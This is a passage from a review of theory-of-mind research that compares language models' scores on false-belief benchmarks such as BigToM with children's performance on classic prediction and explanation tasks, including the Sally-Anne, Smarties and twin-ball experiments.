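Hu and Zhu conclude that pretrained models have more of this ability than their direct answers show, and that some apparent failures may come from the way researchers obtain those answers. The best evidence for this is that annealing doesn't change the model or tell it what is correct, so if it finds more right answers, the model must already have given each complete answer a fairly high probability.

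The fixed-temperature results make that conclusion less secure. A search at 0.25 favours probable whole answers as strongly as annealing does at the end, yet it tended to lower false-belief scores for two of the three models. The search may be getting stuck, because at that temperature the program rejects most changes that make an answer less probable, and Hu and Zhu set the number of search steps at only 10. A much longer search at 0.25 would test this. If its scores rose to match annealing's, the models' most probable answers would be the better ones. If they did not, something other than finding more probable answers would explain annealing's success.

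The paper's abstract describes the ability as recovered "directly from the base model", but at least two of the three models, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, are instruction-tuned. The experiment cannot show whether they acquired the ability by predicting text or during later training.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) similarly think that reasoning models have become more reliable at finding the solution rather than acquiring a new way of reasoning about minds. They gave these models established psychological tests and newly written variants of simple stories, and found that reasoning models coped better with changes in wording. Their interpretation draws on earlier work which found that reasoning training helps a model reach answers its base model could already produce. Claude was the only model whose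 reasoning they could switch off completely, so their other comparisons also reflect differences between the models themselves.

*AutoToM* also tests whether a model can do the steps of the reasoning but fails to combine them. A program asks GPT-4o to propose possible beliefs and estimate the probabilities in Bayes' rule, then does the calculation itself. In one backward story, a monkey damages some roses and Kavya, a florist, starts arranging them anyway. The program's first attempt omits her action, so its result leaves unclear whether she noticed the damage. The program then searches for a variable to add that would make the answer more certain. The full method raised GPT-4o's score on BigToM from 82.4% to 86.9%, a modest gain given that the program supplies the whole structure of the reasoning.

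A rise in scores can also come from shortcuts. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions, rewarding correct answers in the right format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on Hi-ToM, a test that includes beliefs about other people's beliefs, rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, while its responses became 88% shorter. Training on the correct answers alone, with no written reasoning, worked about as well. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned rules that fit the stories' structure. Annealing cannot teach a model such a rule, because it provides no correct answers to learn from, but it could lead the model to use one it already has.

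Removing the customer's request for oat milk from Noor's story would be one way to check, because her action would then no longer reveal her belief. A model that reasons from her wishes and her action should give an uncertain answer, while one that follows a rule such as "carrying on means she missed the change" would give the same answer as before.

### When more reasoning lowers the score

Longer reasoning does not consistently improve models' performance on tests of mental-state reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four others on three such tests, which did not include BigToM. The reasoning models scored higher than their non-reasoning counterparts in every pairing on ToMBench, a broad test of social understanding, but lower in every pairing on ToMATO, which uses conversations. On Hi-ToM, OpenAI's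 o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Effort made almost no difference on the other two tests.

The drop on Hi-ToM is weak evidence about first-order beliefs. The test includes beliefs nested up to four deep, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks Tom thinks Maria believes. Qwen3-32B got largely the same factual and first-order questions right with reasoning on or off, and the two modes diverged only on nested beliefs.

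Some of the harm may also come from a length limit. Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. On Hi-ToM, wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. If the cap applied to those runs, it may have cut off some responses before the model reached a conclusion. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM when it was forced to answer after at most 1,500 tokens of reasoning, compared with 48.1% when it reasoned freely and 55.8% without reasoning. This could mean that long reasoning leads the model to wrong conclusions, or only that it leaves no room for the answer.

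More reasoning effort can also shift a model's default. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on reworded stories about moved objects. Going from low to high effort raised its false-belief score from 62.5% to 99.5% but cut its true-belief score from 65.5% to 28.5%, so the average stayed at 64.0%. If the test had covered only false beliefs, more reasoning would have seemed to solve the problem.

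### What BigToM scores of 2025 and 2026 include

Kim and colleagues report average scores on BigToM of 98.0% for GPT-4o and 98.3% to 99.2% for versions of o1, an early reasoning model. De Haan and colleagues take their benchmark results from the same paper, so those results are not a second measurement.

Kim and colleagues considered backward questions, but their final test may contain few of them. They started with 600 items, 100 from each of six types, and asked 510 people to answer them, with about 13 ratings per item. They kept only the 249 items with more than 90% agreement, because many of the others had incoherent stories or debatable answers. Agreement averaged 79% on backward false-belief items and 68% on backward true-belief items, compared with 94% on forward false-belief items. Kim and colleagues do not say how many backward items they kept.

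GPT-4o's 98.0% amounts to five mistakes in 249 items. This is good evidence that it handles stories on which people agree, but much weaker evidence that it has no gap on backward questions in general. GPT-4o scored 82.4% in *AutoToM*, which includes backward questions and does not limit its items to those on which people agree.

If the agreement figures are based on BigToM's listed answers, adults did 11 points worse on true beliefs than on false ones when they had to infer the belief from an action. Gandhi and colleagues had only 20 participants and left the direction of the human gap unclear. The larger sample suggests that people often assume the character missed the change, which would make the true belief harder to infer. It also supports the view that many backward stories are uncertain even for a careful reader.

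Other recent averages exclude the backward questions or mix them with easier ones. *Mind the Perspective* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3 Flash, uses only forward belief questions. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) separates belief from action questions but not forward from backward ones. *Jev-ToM* reports an overall score of 85.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna, but half of its 1,200 BigToM questions are the easy controls in which nothing relevant changes.

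| Source | Model | BigToM accuracy (%) | Backward questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | 98.0 | Eligible, but only items with over 90% agreement kept |
| Kim and colleagues | o1, low effort | 99.2 | Same |
| *AutoToM* | GPT-4o | 82.4 | Included |
| *AutoToM* | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 86.3 | Included |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 89.0 on beliefs, 79.0 on actions | No separate score |
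| *Jev-ToM* | GPT-5.6-Luna, low effort | 65.0 on beliefs, 92.0 on actions | Half of the belief questions, judging by BigToM's design |

Luna's 65.0% on beliefs is the most informative of the 2026 scores, because it leaves out the controls. The 400 belief questions come from 50 templates, and BigToM's design gives each template four forward and four backward belief questions of this kind. Luna probably made errors on both. If it had answered the forward questions as accurately as it predicted actions, it would have scored only 38% on the backward ones, which is below the 50% it would get by always giving the reality answer or always giving the original-state answer. Luna is one of OpenAI's cheaper models and ran at low effort, so its score is a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

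## Children predicting what a mistaken person will do

In the best-known false-belief tests for children, the child sees a character miss a change and then answers a forward question by predicting what that character will do. Hu and Zhu's small models answered such questions almost perfectly, but three-year-olds usually get them wrong, and nearly always in the same way.

### Maxi's chocolate, Sally's marble and the Smarties tube

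Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard story in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. When Maxi comes back, the child hearing the story has to point to where he will look for the chocolate.

Each child saw two stories of this kind. In the abstract that PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, Wimmer and Perner report that none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. If the youngest children had been guessing, about a quarter of them would have pointed to the original place both times, so the result suggests that they weren't guessing.

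When 4- to 6-year-olds pointed to the wrong place, they had forgotten where the object started in only about 20% of cases.

The stories then continued with the character wanting either to tell a friend where the object is or to mislead an opponent. Because he is mistaken, he will send the friend to the old place, and when he tries to lie he will send the opponent to the place where the object really is. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search also predicted correctly where he would send the other person 85% of the time. A child who always named the original place would have got the lie wrong, so the continuation, like a true-belief version, helps rule out that strategy.

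In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) adapted the story for two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne hides it in her own box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look when she returns. As control questions, the experimenter then asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. All 61 children answered both correctly. Of the 27 typically developing preschoolers, whose average age was 4 years and 5 months, 23 passed the belief question on both trials. So did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome, but 16 of the 20 autistic children failed both times.

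On the second trial the marble went into the experimenter's pocket, which gave the children three places to choose from. The autistic children who failed all pointed to the pocket, not to Anne's box, so they were not just avoiding the right answer or favouring one position. Baron-Cohen and colleagues don't say where the four preschoolers who failed pointed. Later research has complicated the conclusion about autism. Zimmer's doctoral dissertation at LMU Munich notes that in every such study some autistic children have passed, and that a 2019 review cast serious doubt on whether autistic people have a general deficit in theory of mind.

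A 3-year-old might fail Maxi's story because she loses track of the facts, doesn't see why Maxi would expect the chocolate to be in the cupboard, or misunderstands the question. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, tested these possibilities against their own view that the child lacks a concept. They showed children a familiar Smarties box, which turned out to hold a pencil, and asked what a friend who had not looked inside would think was in it. They also asked the children what they had thought was in it before it was opened.

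In this test the child has just had the mistaken expectation herself, so she knows what people normally expect. Three-year-olds still found it hard. According to Barreau (1999), they cannot reconstruct their own earlier belief, even though they stated it less than ten seconds before. Some researchers have found that it is no easier for them to report what they said than what they thought.

The control questions show that children know the facts, but don't test whether they can reason about a true belief. Later studies added a matched version in which the character's belief is correct. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) write that 3-year-olds typically pass this version while failing the false-belief one, and Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) describe the same pattern for children under 4. The true-minus-false gap is therefore positive at this age, although some older children who pass false-belief tests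 fail true-belief ones.

### How scores change with age

By the late 1990s, psychologists disagreed about whether younger children really failed these tests or only failed badly designed ones. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, collected 77 reports containing 178 studies and analyzed data from 143 of those studies. The data covered 591 conditions, each consisting of one group of children of a particular age who took one version of a test.

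Their main analysis used 362 conditions that asked about someone else's belief and met stricter standards. On average, children in the stricter set answered 98% of the control questions correctly. The best-fitting line through the results was:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months

Here p is the proportion of correct answers, so the left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of being right. The odds nearly triple with each year of age. The table shows the accuracy that the equation gives at different ages.

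| Age | False-belief accuracy (%) | Compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years 6 months | 22 | Worse |
| 3 years | 33 | Worse |
| 3 years 8 months | 50 | The same |
| 4 years | 59 | Better |
| 5 years | 81 | Better |

The equation's rounded figures slightly overstate the accuracy of the youngest children, who were wrong more than 80% of the time according to Wellman and colleagues. Children did reliably worse than chance up to 3 years and 5 months, and reliably better than chance from the age of 4. The age at which they improved varied between countries. At an age when American children were right half the time, the model's estimates are 69% for Australian children and 40% for Japanese children. But accuracy rose with age in the same way everywhere, including among Baka children in Africa and Quechua-speaking children in Peru.

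Children did equally well on false-belief tests whether the character was a doll, a drawing or a real person, and whether the test involved a moved object or a box with surprising contents. They also did equally well whether they were asked where the character would look, what he thought or what he would say. Children seem to have a single difficulty that affects predicting both what someone will think and what they will do. GPT-3.5, by contrast, often named the right belief in a BigToM story but predicted the wrong action.

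Four changes did help. For each, the table gives the improvement in the odds of a correct answer and the accuracy that would result for children who would otherwise be right half the time.

| Change to the test | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by | Accuracy instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the object to trick the character | 1.90 | 66% |
| The child helps to make the change | 1.96 | 66% |
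| The object is gone by the time of the question | 2.17 | 68% |
| The story states or pictures the character's belief | 1.92 | 66% |

Wellman and colleagues also fitted a model that combined age with whether the task included a trick, a missing object and a stated belief. In this model, the odds of a correct answer are about ten times higher on the easiest version than on the hardest, the same gain as being almost two years older. Even on the easiest version, children scored above chance only from 3 years and 4 months.

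Adding a stated belief to BigToM's stories had a large effect on language models. Some of the children's tests also stated the belief, so a child could pass by repeating what she had just heard. In one study, Cookie Monster announced that he thought his cookie was in the red box, and the experimenter immediately asked where Cookie Monster thought it was. Children aged 2½ and 3 got more than 85% of these questions right, but both boxes were empty, so the children had no real location to name instead.

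Children often don't repeat a person's stated belief when it conflicts with a fact they know. In another study, 3-year-olds knew that a cup hidden behind a screen was blue. A woman called Ellie, who could not see it, said, "I think the cup is white." When asked what colour Ellie thought it was, the children tended to answer blue. The models in 2023 made the opposite error by repeating a stated belief that was out of date.

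### Why low scores mean reality answers

Nearly all the tests in the meta-analysis offered two possible answers, so a group of guessing children would score about 50%, not 20%. Suppose that each child either understands false beliefs, guesses, or always names the present location. If none of them understand, a score of 20% means that 40% are guessing, since half of those guesses will be right, and the other 60% always name the present location. If a few do understand, fewer can be guessing, and the share who always name the present location must be higher than 60%.

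Children also usually repeat their answers on similar tests. Across 52 reports of children who took two or more such tests, they gave the same answer 84% of the time on average, and 81% of the time where the average age was under 3 years and 8 months. Random guesses between two answers would match only 50% of the time. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) likewise write that younger children typically fail by saying where or what the object really is.

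*What do four-year-olds have in common with Frege?* (Counihan, 2002) reports a pilot study of 11 Dutch preschoolers aged between 2 years 11 months and 4 years. While the teacher was out of the room, each child hid with an experimenter in a play tent. When asked whether the teacher had seen them hide, all but one child said no, some with delight. When asked where the teacher thought they were, almost every child answered "here" or "in the tent".

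These children knew that the teacher couldn't perceive their hiding place, but didn't use this to work out what she believed. Counihan notes that they may have been answering a simpler question, such as where they were now. That would still be a reality answer, but it would be weaker evidence of how well they understood belief.

A score near 50% is harder to interpret. Half the children in the group may understand while the other half give the reality answer, or most of them may be guessing. Wellman and colleagues found that groups scoring close to chance tended to be less consistent from one test to the next, which suggests that many of the children in them were confused. The youngest children score at about chance on tests in which someone has eaten Maxi's chocolate, up from well below chance when the chocolate still exists. With no present location to name, they stop making the usual error,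 but they don't reliably answer correctly.

### A missing concept or facts that are hard to ignore

One explanation is that young children don't yet have the concept of a belief that can be false. Wellman and Perner have both defended versions of this. On Wellman's version, a 3-year-old understands that people want things and see things, but not that they have a mental picture of the world that may be wrong. Such a child would predict that Maxi will go to the new cupboard, because he wants his chocolate and the chocolate is there.

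The rival explanation is that young children have the concept but can't show it. Alan Leslie proposed that a special mechanism for understanding mental states starts working early in life, and that a separate "selection processor" limits how well a child can apply it. The standard tests put heavy demands on this processor. Stephanie Carlson and Louis Moses focus on inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a thought or action that doesn't suit the task. People usually point to where things are and say what is true, and a child has to suppress both habits to pass a false-belief test. Bloom and German (2000) add that the test is difficult even for a child who knows that beliefs can be false, because she has to follow two characters' actions and answer the question.

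In the meta-analysis, making the facts easier to ignore did not raise young children above chance, as it should have if suppression were their only problem. The experiment that came closest to a complete test, by Jacqueline Woolley, combined the trick, the missing object and the child's own participation. Children of about 3 years and 3 months answered 14 of 38 questions correctly, or 37%.

Wellman and colleagues also argue that easier tests should help younger children more than older ones, and they found about equal improvement at all ages. This is weaker evidence, because if children gradually get better at suppressing the facts between 3 and 5, a test that demands less suppression would help at all of those ages.

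The meta-analysis includes only studies collected by January 1998, so a newer version of the test could still change the conclusion. Medical Xpress' *How to pass the false-belief task before your fourth birthday* (2012) describes one candidate, an altered task that Paula Rubio-Fernández and Bart Geurts gave to 3-year-olds alongside the Smarties task. Any such version would have to show that children pass because they understand the character's belief, since they can easily pass a simpler test for another reason, as the example of Cookie Monster's box shows.

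The evidence that self-control matters is nonetheless strong. Carlson and Moses found a correlation of about 0.6 between inhibitory control and theory-of-mind scores, and some of it remained after they allowed for age and verbal intelligence. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged 3 to 6. They found a moderate link between false-belief understanding and executive function, a wider set of abilities that includes inhibitory control, planning and switching between rules. The link was similar in children from different cultures.

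A correlation like this can arise in two ways. During the test, children with better self-control may be better at holding back the answer that matches reality. Or children may need self-control earlier, to turn their attention from the world to people's thoughts often enough to form the concept of belief. In the second case, making the test easier would not be enough to help children who have not yet formed the concept.

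Wellman and colleagues combine the two explanations by suggesting that good self-control lets a young child avoid the systematic error and score about 50%, but that the child needs the concept to do better. This fits the results for the missing chocolate well. It would also explain why an easier test can raise scores as much as almost two years of development, yet no combination of changes to the test brings the youngest children to reliable success.

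Several other findings don't settle whether younger children lack the concept of belief. Children are as bad at reporting their own past beliefs as they are at judging other people's, with almost identical scores at the younger ages. A missing concept would produce that result, but so would knowledge of the present facts if it interfered with both answers. Rakoczy (2015) points out that children master a variety of belief tests at about the same age, as one would expect if a single concept lay behind them all. Shared demands on self-control could have the same effect. Adults, who certainly have the concept, also let what they know distort their judgement of others (the curse of knowledge), so a pull towards the facts is not in itself a sign that the concept is missing.

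Another approach is to use an equally demanding test that doesn't involve minds. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes one that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its original place, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the ball is in the photograph. Preschoolers have trouble with this too, which counts against the idea that they lack only a concept of belief. They may have trouble with anything that represents the world as it no longer is, which is Perner's view, or they may just be unable to stop thinking about where the ball is now.

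### What language contributes

Deaf children whose parents can hear often have fewer conversations about what people think and want. Wellman and colleagues note that these children also do poorly on false-belief tests. Hearing children whose families often talked about emotions when the children were 2 understood belief better at 4. Zimmer cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Milligan and colleagues that links false-belief understanding to language ability. Zimmer also cites research in which training children under 3 in words for mental states helped them understand knowledge and ignorance.

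Language probably does more than help children understand the story and the question. It may also help them to form the idea that someone can be wrong. Wellman and colleagues report that scores rise with age in a similar way even on a test that uses no words. A clearer question, such as where Maxi will look *first*, should help children who misunderstood the original, but this wording helped only the older children.

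Jill and Peter de Villiers proposed that learning a piece of grammar called the sentence complement gives children a way to represent a false belief without treating it as a fact. In "Maxi thinks that the chocolate is in the cupboard", the complement is the part after "thinks", which can be false even when the whole sentence is true. Language models can read and write such sentences fluently and still answer with the object's real location, so the grammar isn't enough, at least for them.

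The meaning of the verb matters as well. "Think" is non-factive, meaning that what follows may be false, whereas "know" implies that it is true. In one experiment, children heard two conflicting statements and had to decide which to follow. Three-year-olds chose at random, but by age 4, children preferred a statement with "know" to one with "think" or "guess". German-speaking children did worse, scoring above chance on only some of these contrasts at age 5. Children seem to master these verbs too late for mastery to be required for passing a false-belief test, though a partial grasp could still help.

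### What infants seem to expect

If infants already understood false beliefs, the failures at 3 would have to come from the demands of the test. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported evidence of this in 2005. Their experiment relied on infants' tendency to look longer at events they don't expect:

1. An infant of 15 months watched an adult hide a toy in one of two boxes and later reach into that box.
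2. The toy moved to the other box, and the adult either saw this or did not.
3. The adult reached into one of the boxes and stopped, while the researchers timed how long the infant looked.

When the adult had not seen the toy move, infants looked longer if she reached into the box that really held it. They seemed to expect her to act on her false belief.

An infant with no idea of what people believe could produce the same result by using a simpler rule, that people search where they last saw something. This rule gives the correct prediction whether or not the adult saw the move, so adding a true-belief version of the test doesn't rule it out. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) note that some infant tests also require infants only to distinguish people who know something from people who don't. An infant who expected an uninformed adult to search in the wrong place would look longer when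 she searched in the right one, even if the infant attributed no particular belief to her.

Victoria Southgate and colleagues tried to exclude that possibility in 2007 by recording where children looked *before* the adult acted. The 25-month-olds they tested looked towards where the adult would wrongly expect to find a ball. Wendy Clements and Perner had earlier found that many older children, between 3 and 4½, looked at the right place while giving the wrong answer out loud. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill explain such results with two separate systems, one that develops early and is fast but inflexible, and another that develops later and allows children to answer questions.

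Other laboratories have had trouble repeating the infant results. Zimmer lists two failed replications of Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment and five of Southgate's. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds with four measures and could not reproduce the earlier results for anticipatory looking or for a test based on interaction. Kampis and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, concluded that Southgate's method does not reliably get children to predict an action at all. Their result leaves open whether 2-year-olds understand false beliefs, but it removes an important piece of evidence that they do.

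The published studies probably also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A 2019 meta-analysis that Zimmer describes found signs of publication bias, with small studies reporting larger effects. It also found that studies measuring looking time after an event, as Onishi and Baillargeon did, had more success than studies using other methods. *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, a 2018 paper by Poulin-Dubois and colleagues, described the question as unresolved and called for large joint experiments to settle it.

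Positive results have continued to appear. In *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), toddlers watched two helpers each open a box for someone who wanted a toy. When the helpers had not seen the toys move, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the wanted toy used to be, even though this did not help. This suggests that they judged the helper's intention and took her mistaken belief into account, but they could also have chosen her by remembering what each helper had last seen.

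ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same experiment, started with an easier distinction than true versus false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports whether people look ahead differently depending on whether a character knows where something is. The 703 adults clearly did. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated simple goal-directed actions. Schuwerk and colleagues say the limit could be in what toddlers understand or in how well they can show it. The collaboration has not yet used the method to test false beliefs.

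## Children working back from an action to a belief

In a prediction test, the child has to say where Maxi will look for his chocolate. In an explanation test, the child sees him open the empty cupboard and has to say why. Of the tests used with children, explanation tests are the closest to BigToM's backward questions, because the child works back from an action to the belief behind it.

Explanation tasks also bear on whether 3-year-olds lack the concept of a false belief or have it but cannot set aside the facts. A child who explains Maxi's search doesn't have to point to an empty cupboard when the chocolate is in another. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that explaining should also be easier because the search itself shows that the usual assumption that people act correctly does not hold this time.

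### Explaining a search in the wrong place

Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman reported in 1989 that 3-year-olds could explain a person's action by referring to a false belief. In one of their stories, Jane is looking for her kitten under the piano, but it is under a chair. According to Atance and O'Neill, in *Acting and Planning on the Basis of a False Belief*, 65% of the children gave at least one explanation that referred to a false belief, such as "She thinks it's under the piano".

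In Bartsch and Wellman's second experiment, a puppet with a cut looks for a Band-Aid in a box that the child knows is empty. Children scored 66% on explanations and 31% on predictions, according to Putko and Złotogórska (2014) in *Predictions of Actions and Their Justifications in False-Belief Tasks*.

Most of that lead came from answers to a prompt. When children could not say why Bill was looking there, the experimenters asked, "What does Bill think?", and many then mentioned Band-Aids. Without these prompted answers, about as many children explained correctly as predicted correctly. Perner, Lang and Kloo (2002), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, point out that a young child may take a question about what Bill thinks as one about what he wants. The box was also empty, so the children had no other contents to name, as with Cookie Monster's empty boxes.

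In 1990, Louis Moses and John Flavell put other things, such as rocks or a toy car, in the Band-Aid box. With this change, children in their first experiment were not meaningfully better at explaining a character's action than at predicting it. In the second experiment, a character with a hurt hand searched the box and discovered what it held. Atance and O'Neill report that only 3% of the 3-year-olds' explanations mentioned her false belief. The children said that she wanted Band-Aids or that there was a car in the box, or they said nothing.

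Moses and Flavell also asked what the character was thinking just before she looked and after she had found the wrong contents. Many of the younger children who answered "Band-Aids" to the first question gave the same answer to the second. The second question works like a true-belief control, because by then the character's belief matches the facts. A child who gives the same answer to both questions may be reporting what the character wants, so the correct first answer is poor evidence that the child understood the character's mistake.

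In 1998, Heinz Wimmer and Heinz Mayringer reused the story of a moved object. Ann hides her book in the cloakroom cupboard and goes out to play, and her teacher moves it to the playroom. When Ann comes back, she goes to the cloakroom, and the child being tested has to say why. Fewer than a third of the children between 3½ and 4½ gave an acceptable explanation, even though "Because the book was in here" was accepted. Wimmer and Mayringer found that correct explanations were about as common as correct predictions across the whole sample, and concluded that explanation does not develop before prediction.

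In *False Belief Prediction and Explanation*, Bartsch (1998) disputed that conclusion and gave a theoretical reason why understanding should appear earlier in explanations. Wimmer and Mayringer (1998) defended their evidence in a reply with the same title.

A later experiment by Perner and colleagues supports Wimmer and Mayringer. They told moved-object stories to 73 Austrian children between 2 years 9 months and 5 years 8 months. The children got 61% of the predictions right but only 32% of the explanations. Fifteen children made two correct predictions without giving a single correct explanation, and only two did the reverse.

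But a child may understand why Ann went to the cloakroom without explaining it. Atance and O'Neill's experiment shows how often this can happen. They showed 63 three-year-olds a crayon box, asked what was in it and sent them to fetch some paper to draw on. The box turned out to hold candles. The experimenter then asked each child what she had first thought was inside and why she had gone to get the paper. A second test used a juice box full of sand.

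The children correctly reported their original, false belief about half the time. Even right after doing so, they used that belief to explain their action in only 6 of 60 answers. More often they gave a purpose or a wish, such as "For drawing". These are sensible reasons, but a researcher who counted only mentions of belief would conclude that hardly any of the children understood.

When children reported their original belief wrongly, they gave a sensible reason for their action only 19% of the time, and mentioned the false belief in 5 of 63 answers. They had fetched the paper themselves moments before, which made sense only if they expected crayons, yet they seldom inferred the belief from the action.

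### Which twin left the room?

In 1995, Elizabeth Robinson and Peter Mitchell published a test that does not require children to explain an action in their own words. Identical twins put their ball in a box and one of them leaves. The other keeps playing with the ball, puts it in a second box and leaves too. When the twins return, each goes to a different box. The child has to choose between two reasons why one twin went to the empty box: either he left the room early, or he stayed behind and kept playing. Because the twins look the same, the child has to work out from the boy's choice of box whether he was there when the ball was moved.

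Children chose the right explanation far more often than they made the right prediction, by 87% to 45% in one experiment and 67% to 15% in another. But a child who doesn't understand belief can pick the right explanation half the time by guessing, whereas in a prediction test she will usually name the object's real location and be wrong.

Perner and colleagues estimate the effect of guessing in the second experiment. They assume that the 15% who predicted correctly understood belief and that the other 85% guessed, which would give 42.5% correct explanations by luck. Subtracting this from the observed 67% leaves 24.5%, only 9.5 points above the prediction score, so they conclude that guessing explains almost the entire difference between the explanation and prediction scores.

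This calculation removes too much. It treats 85% of the children as guessing but concludes that 24.5% understood, which adds up to more than 100%. If u is the share who understood and everyone else guessed, then:

67% = u + ½ × (100% − u)

This makes u 34%, which is 19 points above the prediction score. The same formula gives 74% for the other experiment, which is 29 points above its prediction score. Guessing therefore explains well over half of the difference in one experiment and less than a third in the other.

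The rest of the difference could come from a shortcut, if some children simply connect being away with going to the empty box. For this shortcut to explain all of the remaining difference, children who did not understand belief would have needed to choose correctly 61% of the time in one experiment and 76% in the other. In their first experiment, Perner and colleagues gave twin stories and two prediction tests to 56 children aged between 3 years 1 month and 6 years 2 months. The 17 children who failed both predictions answered 23 of 40 twin questions correctly, or 58%. That is close to 61% but well below 76%, although so few answers leave a wide margin of error.

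The table shows the percentage of correct explanations and correct predictions. For questions with two options, it also shows the estimated percentage of children who understood, after correcting for guessing. The 78% score excludes unanswered questions.

| Experiment | How children explained | Explanations | Corrected for guessing | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartsch and Wellman, second experiment | In their own words, with a prompt | 66 | – | 31 |
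| Robinson and Mitchell, fifth experiment | Choice of two | 87 | 74 | 45 |
| Robinson and Mitchell, sixth experiment | Choice of two | 67 | 34 | 15 |
| Perner and colleagues, first experiment | Choice of two | 78 | 56 | 59 |
| Perner and colleagues, first experiment | In their own words | 45 | – | 59 |
| Perner and colleagues, second experiment | In their own words | 32 | – | 61 |

Robinson and Mitchell's results are the best evidence that working back from an action to a belief is easier than predicting an action, but Perner and colleagues did not find the same advantage with similar stories. When children have to explain an action in their own words without a helpful prompt, they do about as well as they do on prediction, or worse. Putko and Złotogórska list studies with results in both directions and suspect that differences between the tasks are responsible. Powell and Carey (2017), in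 *Executive function depletion in children and its impact on theory of mind*, describe the two kinds of test as about equally hard.

In all of these tests, the action reveals the error, because the child knows where the object is and sees the character look somewhere else. If spotting the error were the main difficulty, children should find explaining the action much easier than predicting it, and they usually don't. The experiments don't show how children would do with an action that leaves the error in doubt. Testing that would require the same story with two endings, one in which the character's action is plainly mistaken and one in which it could fit either a true or a false belief.

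### Whether explaining takes less self-control

If prediction tests are hard only because children must hold back the object's real location, self-control should matter less for explanation. Perner and colleagues measured self-control with a card game in which children sorted by colour and then had to switch to another rule, such as size. In their first experiment, scores on the game had a correlation of 0.65 with both predictions and the choice of explanation. They concluded that holding back the facts is not the main or only problem. The correlation might instead arise because self-control helps earlier, while the child is forming the concept of belief.

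Powell and Carey tested whether children also need self-control during the explanation itself. They had 102 children aged 4 and 5 play one of two games. The demanding game required the child to hit a symbol whenever a blue square appeared but hold still for a red circle, while the other required no such restraint. Each child then predicted one mistaken search and explained another. The demanding game made children worse at both predicting and explaining, which suggests that attributing a false belief takes effort even when the child does not have to name an empty location.

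The method has a mixed record, however. A large 2016 study of adults did not find that a particular tiring task made people worse at the task that followed. When Powell and Carey tested the demanding game on other children, it reduced self-control in 5-year-olds but had no clear effect on 4-year-olds as a group.

### How the tasks compare with a BigToM story

The explanation tests differ from BigToM, and from each other, in how much of the reasoning they leave to the child.

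| Task | What the story reveals about perceptual access | What is left to infer | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor's milk (BigToM, backward) | Nothing about whether she saw the swap | Whether she saw it, and so what she believes | Choosing the statement that gives her belief |
| Jane's kitten | Nothing | That she thinks the kitten is under the piano | Mentioning her belief |
| The Band-Aid box | The character sees the box before seeing inside it | That the character expects Band-Aids | Mentioning that belief |
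| Ann's book | She was outside when her teacher moved it | That she still thinks it is in the cloakroom | Mentioning her belief or the book's earlier place |
| The twins' ball | One twin was away, but the child can't tell which | Whether this twin was away | Choosing "he had left" |

The twin story is the closest to Noor's, because the child has to infer from an action whether the person saw the change. It is still easier, since the child knows that exactly one twin missed the move and can compare the two boys as they go to different boxes. Noor acts alone, and using the pitcher looks like a mistake only to a reader who remembers that the customer asked for oat milk. The child also has to work out only what the boy was doing when the ball moved, whereas the BigToM question also requires inferring what Noor believes.

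The explanation tests mostly ask only about the mistaken character, so unlike BigToM they provide no gap between true-belief and false-belief scores. Perner and colleagues ask only about the twin who goes to the empty box, and Powell and Carey ask only about the character who looks in the wrong place. The later accounts of the four older studies report false-belief scores but no true-belief scores. Atance and O'Neill cite Bartsch and Wellman's work as evidence that 3-year-olds can explain actions by true beliefs as well as desires, but they give no figure.

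A true-belief score would be hard to interpret if children explained actions in their own words. If Jane looked under the chair, where the kitten really is, "because she wants her kitten" would be a good explanation, and a child would have no reason to mention belief. The false-belief scores have a related weakness, because a child could describe the original state ("Because the book was in here") without considering what Ann believes.

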